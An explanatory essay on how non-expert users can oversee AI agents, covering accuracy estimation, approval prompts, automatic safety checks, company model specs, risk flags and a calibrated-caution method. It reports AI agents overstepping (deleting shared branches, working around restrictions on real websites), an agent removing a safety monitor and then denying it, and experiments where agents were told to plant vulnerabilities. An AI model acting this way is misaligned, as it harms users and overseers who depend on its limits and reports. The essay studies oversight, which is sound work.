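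The estimate from the "no" replies takes three steps. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy.

1. If the AI is right, the specialist never excludes its answer.
2. If the AI is wrong, the specialist excludes its answer with probability 1/(*K* − 1).
3. The expected share of the AI's answers that specialists exclude is therefore *r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1).

Rearranging gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

With four options and 5% of the AI's answers excluded, the AI's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (*K* − 1)*q̂* − (*K* − 2), where *K* is the number of options and *q̂* is the share of answers that are not excluded. With *K* = 4 and *q̂* = 0.95, this also gives 85%.

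Multiplying by *K* − 1 makes the estimate sensitive to chance. If specialists exclude 5 answers out of 100, the estimate is 85%, and one more exclusion lowers it to 82%. This estimate needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions to be as precise as one from known right answers, or about 3.4 times in this example.

Yin and colleagues tried this on standard multiple-choice tests, using small OpenAI models. They chose enough exclusions to match the precision of 300 known answers (120 for GPQA) and averaged three runs:

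| Test | Options | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from exclusions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 10 | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| MedQA-USMLE, medicine | 4 | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 4 | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| MATH, direct answers | 5 | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| MATH, step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 81.4% |

The estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Combining exclusions with some known answers reduced the average error to 1.4 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the AI had to choose among 16 industries, the estimate from exclusions was about 11% with a typical error of 16 points, which made it almost worthless.

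Exclusions also served as the score in an automatic search for better agent designs. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on tests of science, mathematics and medical abstracts, so exclusions can guide improvement as well as measure it.

No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so every exclusion was correct and every draw was random. The results support the mathematics but do not show how well real specialists would do.

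Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, had earlier asked workers to make exclusions on a much easier task. Workers saw a picture with four possible labels and had to choose one that was wrong. They mistakenly chose the correct label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. They also favoured labels that were easy to recognise, such as "pizza". The best image classifier trained on one set of these exclusions was right 38% of the time, compared with 64% for the best one trained on artificial, error-free exclusions.

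Asking each specialist about a single option prevents them from choosing a favourite, but they can still be wrong. Suppose 5% of exclusions mistakenly reject the right answer, whatever the AI said. An AI that is right 85% of the time would then lose 9% of its answers to exclusions:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.09

The formula would put its accuracy at 73%, so a small error rate among specialists can make a good AI look mediocre. A poor AI can also look good if specialists hesitate to rule out wrong answers that sound plausible.

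### Where the expertise comes from

Exclusions could help when something breaks. Suppose the shop's checkout fails and the agent blames one of four things: the shop software, the freelancer's changes, the hosting company or the payment service. The people responsible for each can often rule out their own part without knowing the real cause. Yin and colleagues suggest this kind of debugging as an application.

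If the agent blames the hosting company and the company shows that its systems were working, the owner knows the agent is wrong. She learns less if a randomly chosen specialist does not reject the agent's answer. If the agent is normally right 85% of the time, this result raises the chance that it is right this time to about 89% (0.85/0.95). She will never see enough failures to estimate the agent's accuracy herself, but a company that supports thousands of shops might.

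She would still need to know that these were the only four possibilities. She would also need the specialists to be honest, and a hosting company has an obvious reason to say the fault lies elsewhere.

The protocol of small checks also depends on expertise, because someone has to write a list of rules such that every false claim breaks at least one. If the owner's 20 rules leave out file uploads, she can check all 20 perfectly and still accept a site that lets strangers upload malicious programs. The guarantee covers only the claim that the site obeys the list, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc warn that a formal claim may not capture what the user originally meant.

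An AI that writes the checks may get them wrong. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system in which one agent writes a test of whether an exploit worked and another criticises the test. One draft of the test only searched the program's output for "RecursionError", the name of a Python error, so an exploit could pass by printing that word. The critic pointed this out, but a user who cannot read code would have seen only that the test passed.

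Even a well-designed test can miss effects it was not written to detect. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports trying each test on a known exploit first, but still acknowledges that a program may suffer other security consequences that the test does not detect.

Nobody has yet shown that people can carry out these checks reliably enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it, with no human verifier. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (2026), which makes no formal guarantee. The questioning model chose its own challenges instead of following the protocol, so the results do not test the protocol's guarantees either.

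These results show how much depends on the verifier. On a difficult science test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers (15%) and 101 of 151 right ones (67%) without any change. On a harder test, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%), so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. When the other model deliberately defended wrong answers on the easier test, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them.

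People may find even small checks difficult. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Comparing two strings is much easier than judging a step in an argument, so the planted secret should work better than most checks.

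The 1% error rate used above is therefore an assumption, and it has to hold even when the AI presents true information in a confusing way. An average error rate from a user study would not show that it does. If the owner made mistakes on 10% of her checks, she would need six half-chance checks instead of five, and a true claim might pass all six only 53% of the time.

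## Whether an agent should warn about what the user cannot assess

Debates and small checks help a user who already knows there is something to check, but often only the agent knows. Suppose the shop owner's agent is about to change how her site stores passwords. It could first send her a flag, a warning that the change is risky and that she probably can't judge it herself. Coding agents already interrupt users to ask for permission, and how people answer those prompts gives some idea of how they would respond to a flag.

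### What an approval prompt asks

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent used to ask by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). When it asks, the user sees the command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking.

Suppose the agent asks the shop owner whether it may run "rm -r storage/sessions". She could look up the command and learn that it deletes a folder, but she would still need to know whether the agent is working on the test copy or the live shop, whether the folder holds anything besides login records, whether last night's backup includes it, and whether the test requires deleting it. She couldn't learn any of this from the command. A developer who had followed the session might know most of it, but she would have to ask the agent, whose request she is supposed to be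 judging.

Users can clarify other requests without any expertise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of agents that overstepped. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it started deleting those on the shared server. Both users knew what they meant and could have answered a plain question about it.

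The shop owner could likewise say which orders are her test orders. She can answer questions about what she wants but not about what a command will do, and if the agent shows her only a command, she can't tell which kind of question it raises.

### How people answer

According to that post, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these rates don't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety. Still, people evidently read plans, perhaps because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and comes before they have approved many prompts.

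In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that it wanted customers to use.

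That check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six. Having them review what the check missed would therefore have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for the attention of more than a thousand people.

Users supervise differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by CFA UK, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped watching it. Part of the increase in sessions without approvals may come from people changing a default they found annoying, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text.

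On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) lists offering the user a choice between approaches as the agent's most common reason for stopping, at 35%. Most of these pauses may not have been warnings, so the study does not show how often the agent recognises danger. The shop owner may also be unable to choose between two technical approaches.

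In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its apps. In auto mode, a check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. This removes most prompts, and the remaining ones matter more because they concern actions already flagged as risky.

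### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that the model may need to take active steps to make its work overseeable by humans, because it works so quickly and skilfully. This goes further than answering honestly when asked. An agent that leaves 3,000 accurate log entries has hidden nothing, but it has done little to help the shop owner oversee it.

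OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Under the heading of honesty, OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The October 2025 version already listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to reduce harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

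Under the 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should also state its assumption or ask the user when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that place a large burden on the user and go beyond what the request implies.

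If the user still wants to go ahead after the warning, the model should generally respect the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes the position as warning people that they are making a mistake but letting them make it. OpenAI argues that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. OpenAI also ranks its rules. The rule on controlling and communicating side effects used to be at the top level, which no instruction can override, but it is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Still, a non-expert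 like the shop owner might waive the rule to stop the interruptions without knowing what it protects her from.

Neither company seems to have a rule for a user who would not understand the answer. The changed bank details make a good example because the user can telephone the supplier to check them. But if the agent asks the shop owner for specific permission to convert her customers' password records, she can simply say yes, and the agent learns nothing from her reply about whether the conversion is safe.

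Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The rules describe the company's aims, so a user cannot assume that her agent will follow them.

### Reasons to warn her, and what can go wrong

The best reason for an agent to flag gaps is that it may be the only source of information about them. If it guessed a setting it could not look up, the guess looks the same on the server as a verified setting, and an automatic check of the agent's commands would not detect the difference. The owner will never ask about the guess. The agent could point it out in one sentence, while an expert who reviews the site later would have to find it among hundreds of correct settings.

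Flags also affect whether she has consented. She agreed to a security test, and most people would say that covers page requests and dummy accounts. It is much less clear that she agreed to let the agent store a copy of her customer list on another company's server if nobody told her the test would involve this. She can object to that without understanding the technology, as long as someone tells her about it.

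The obvious objection is fatigue, and Anthropic's testers show how serious it is. Users will probably react to a flag that looks like every other prompt with the same reflex. But the numbers are evidence against frequent requests in technical language, and flags can be rare and plainly worded. An agent could collect its doubts and raise them when it proposes a plan, which is when users do push back, and interrupt the run only for actions that can't wait. Even rare flags may not keep people careful for long, since a visible failure made the programmers in the gym study more alert only briefly.

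Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when needed. The shop owner has no security skills to lose, but she won't gain any if the agent does everything. Flags that explain what went wrong might teach her a little over the months, but that small benefit wouldn't justify sending more of them.

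A harder objection is that the agent is judging its own work. It may overlook its own mistake and so have nothing to report, or it may misreport what it did. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The same month, as Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent that behaves like this is unlikely to warn the user about it.

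Anthropic uses a separate model to decide which actions to block. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve an action it should block. When the developers left the explanations and tool results in, the model became worse at catching actions that went too far. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's personal agents, with rules that users write and a separate check before the agent acts.

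The separate check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Non-experts are especially vulnerable to this error. Someone who knows the system might ask the agent to update one named file, but the shop owner would ask it to make her site safe, and almost any action can look like part of that request.

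A separate check cannot replace the agent's own flags. It can catch a dangerous command that the agent considers safe, but it has no access to the agent's search results, so it can't tell whether the agent found a job number or guessed it. An honest agent can report that it guessed, but if the agent is dishonest, the owner has to rely on the separate check and on limits to the agent's access.

An agent can also misjudge how much the user knows. If it decides from a few misspelled messages that the shop owner knows nothing, it may give her too many warnings about things she already understands, such as refunds. If she has copied technical phrases from the freelancer's emails, it may take her for an expert and leave the warnings out. OpenAI sensibly tells its models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, but a model that applies this too strictly will say too little to the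 users who most need warnings.

The agent can avoid much of this guesswork by describing the action rather than the user. "I can't undo this" and "I haven't tested this on real accounts" are true whoever reads them. The agent could also ask at the start who will review the technical findings. The user can answer in ten seconds, and her answer is more informative than her writing style.

Finally, a flag can shift blame to the user without giving her any more control. If her customers' passwords leak, the agent's maker can produce a record that she was warned and clicked "approve". She would then be responsible for a change she didn't understand well enough to control. Holding the maker liable might give it less reason to write warnings for its own protection. Even without liability, the flag could include a choice she can safely make without judging the action, such as leaving the site as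 it is until the freelancer has looked. The record could also show that she let the change through without being able to assess it, which would be more accurate than "approved" and more useful to anyone investigating later.

A user who receives a few flags may also treat every unflagged action as cleared, even though the agent has only failed to notice anything wrong with it. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial often made the same mistake with emails that the AI had called safe, despite knowing its error rates.

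### The same flags sent to two people

The usefulness of an agent's flags depends heavily on who reads them. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of which are harmful. It flags four of the harmful actions and 30 harmless ones, so the reader receives 34 flags.

Suppose four of the actions an agent flags are harmful. A non-expert who approves 90% of the flagged actions, regardless of what the warnings contain, will stop an average of 0.4 harmful ones. An expert who judges 90% of them correctly will stop an average of 3.6. The agent could also drop every flagged action without asking anyone.

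| Who decides | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User who approves 90% regardless | 0.4 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Expert who is right 90% of the time | 3.6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nobody (the agent drops all 34) | 4 | 30 | 1 |

The user and the expert block the same number of harmless actions, so they disrupt the agent's work about equally, but the expert stops nine times as much harm. Flagging more harmful actions would hardly help the user. Even if the agent flagged all five, she would stop only 0.5 of them, whereas an expert would stop 2.25 if the agent flagged only half. Without any flags, though, the expert would have no reason to look and would stop nothing, so preventing harm depends both on whether the agent sends a flag and on who receives it.

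The invented user is only slightly worse than real people at recognising danger. If she recognised it as often as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop an average of 0.54 of the four flagged harms. The invented expert may be unrealistically good, since an expert who reads 34 warnings, only four of which matter, could also get tired.

The last row of the table is awkward for anyone who wants to keep a person in charge, because for this user, an agent that quietly gives up on every doubtful action is safer than one that asks her. That agent also gives up on 30 harmless actions, about 3% of the total, and some of those may have been the repairs she wanted. She loses less if the agent can find another way to do the same thing, which is how Claude Code handles a blocked action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead, so the shop owner would have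 to make the decisions that had already proved hardest to settle.

Flags make it affordable to hire an expert, because he can review only the flagged actions. At ten minutes per action, the freelancer would need under six hours to review the 34 flagged actions and about 167 hours to review all 1,000. He would miss the harmful action that the agent didn't flag unless he also checked a sample of the rest.

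### What the agent could do instead of asking her

Suppose the agent finds that the shop stores passwords in an outdated form, and replacing it means converting every customer's record. A failed conversion would be obvious because customers couldn't log in, but if it succeeded and the new form was also weak, they could log in as usual and nobody would notice the weakness. The owner can't judge the change, so asking for her approval achieves little. The agent has at least four other options.

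The agent could make the change reversible by keeping the old records and switching the site back if logins fail. This needs almost nothing from her, because angry customers will tell her if something goes wrong. It doesn't protect against a weak conversion, because nothing would prompt her to switch back. Keeping the old records also weakens security, because an attacker could find them on the server. Somebody would eventually have to delete them, which is irreversible.

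The agent could avoid both problems by repairing the order page, which she can test with two accounts, and leaving the password storage alone. It then couldn't damage the storage, even in ways she would never notice. But if the outdated storage is seriously weak, leaving it in place is also a risk. An agent that always narrowed its work this way would do only the jobs she could check, and those are probably not the ones she most needs help with.

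Of the four options, only pausing for an expert brings in someone who can tell a good conversion from a weak one. Some companies already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a human reviewer. He now lets the automatic check handle all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, he checks each review himself. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop owner has no colleagues who can do this, and the freelancer may take a week to reply. If attackers are already using the flaw, a week is too long, and taking the login page offline in the meantime may be better than either waiting or converting.

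The option that takes the least effort is to state plainly what remains unverified. At the end of the job, the agent could report that it converted all the records and that two test accounts can log in. It could add that it did not check whether old copies survive in the backups, and that someone who knows password storage should confirm the new settings. This statement doesn't prevent harm by itself, but the freelancer is less likely to mistake "converted, not independently checked" for "fixed" and can see where to start. The statement can include only the gaps that the agent knows about and is willing to admit.

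If the owner would notice a change failing, the agent should probably make it in a way that can be undone. If the change could fail without her noticing, the agent should leave the system alone until an expert has looked at it, unless waiting is clearly more dangerous. Every report should state what remains unverified, since doing so takes so little effort. It makes sense to flag a matter to the owner when her own knowledge can settle it, for example when the agent can't tell whether a customer account is real.

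### Setting a threshold for holding back

An agent that holds back when in doubt needs a threshold for how much doubt should stop it. If the threshold is too low, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too high, the agent does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts the threshold based on outcomes, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

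At each step, the agent has several possible actions, one of which is a cautious option that does no harm, such as leaving the decision to someone else. The agent gives each action a score *U* for usefulness. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action too. The method then adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the cautious option:

Δ(action) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(action) − *q*ᵢ(cautious option)|

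Here *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do. It is enough that their scores change when an action departs from the safe choice. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

*U* − *λ*Δ

where *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. After each action, the method changes *λ*:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

The loss *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, *α* is the share of harmful actions the user will tolerate, and *η* controls how fast *λ* moves.

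Suppose the agent can install a repair on the live shop, with a usefulness of 0.9, or leave it on the test copy for someone to review, with a usefulness of 0.5. The overseers' scores for the two differ by 1.0 in total. The agent holds back once *λ* reaches 0.4, because the penalty then cancels the extra usefulness. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, each harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. If *λ* starts at zero, it takes two harmful actions in quick succession to make the agent hold back. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful one, which is how the method keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions at one in 20.

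Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm over *n* actions is at most

*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*n*

where *λ*₀ is the starting value and *λ̄* is the value at which the agent always takes the cautious option. If *λ̄* is 0.4 in the shop example, the limit after 100 actions is about 7.3%, and it approaches 5% as the agent continues. The proof makes no assumption about which situations the agent will meet, so it holds even if someone chooses them to cause trouble.

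The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told the agent to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always honest and served as the cautious option. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four randomly chosen files, and did not know what kind of vulnerability to expect.

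| Setting | Vulnerable patch chosen | Problem solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the cautious patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerate 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Tolerate 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Ignore the overseers | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to the rate the researchers had set, as it is meant to. At the 5% setting, the agent solved about seven more problems than it would have by always choosing the cautious patch, but it let through 15 vulnerable patches, a trade few shop owners would accept.

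The method did better in a text adventure game, where the harms were ethical violations such as lying or stealing. An agent without restraint committed them on 21.5% of its moves. With a limit of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent's score did not drop (55.5 against 54.0). With a limit of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, slightly over the limit, probably because 100 moves were too few for the method to settle. How much caution reduces performance seems to depend on how often the risky option is also the more useful one.

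Overman and Bayati point out that their method controls an average over many actions and is not well suited to rare catastrophes. The method also needs a starting value for *λ*, and an agent that starts at *λ* = 0 becomes cautious only after it has done some harm. That early harm may be acceptable if it is a clumsy edit on a test copy, but not if the agent deletes the only record of last year's orders.

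The method also needs someone to find out whether each action was harmful, which the shop owner can't do. If she doesn't notice that a repair has weakened her login page, the method counts the repair as harmless and lowers *λ* by 0.015, so each unnoticed harm makes the agent a little bolder.

The freelancer could review the work later and supply the missing outcomes. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when reports arrive late, but a delay of up to *D* actions adds *D*/*n* to the limit after *n* actions. If he is up to 100 actions behind, the limit after 1,000 actions is about 15%, three times the rate of harm she had agreed to tolerate.
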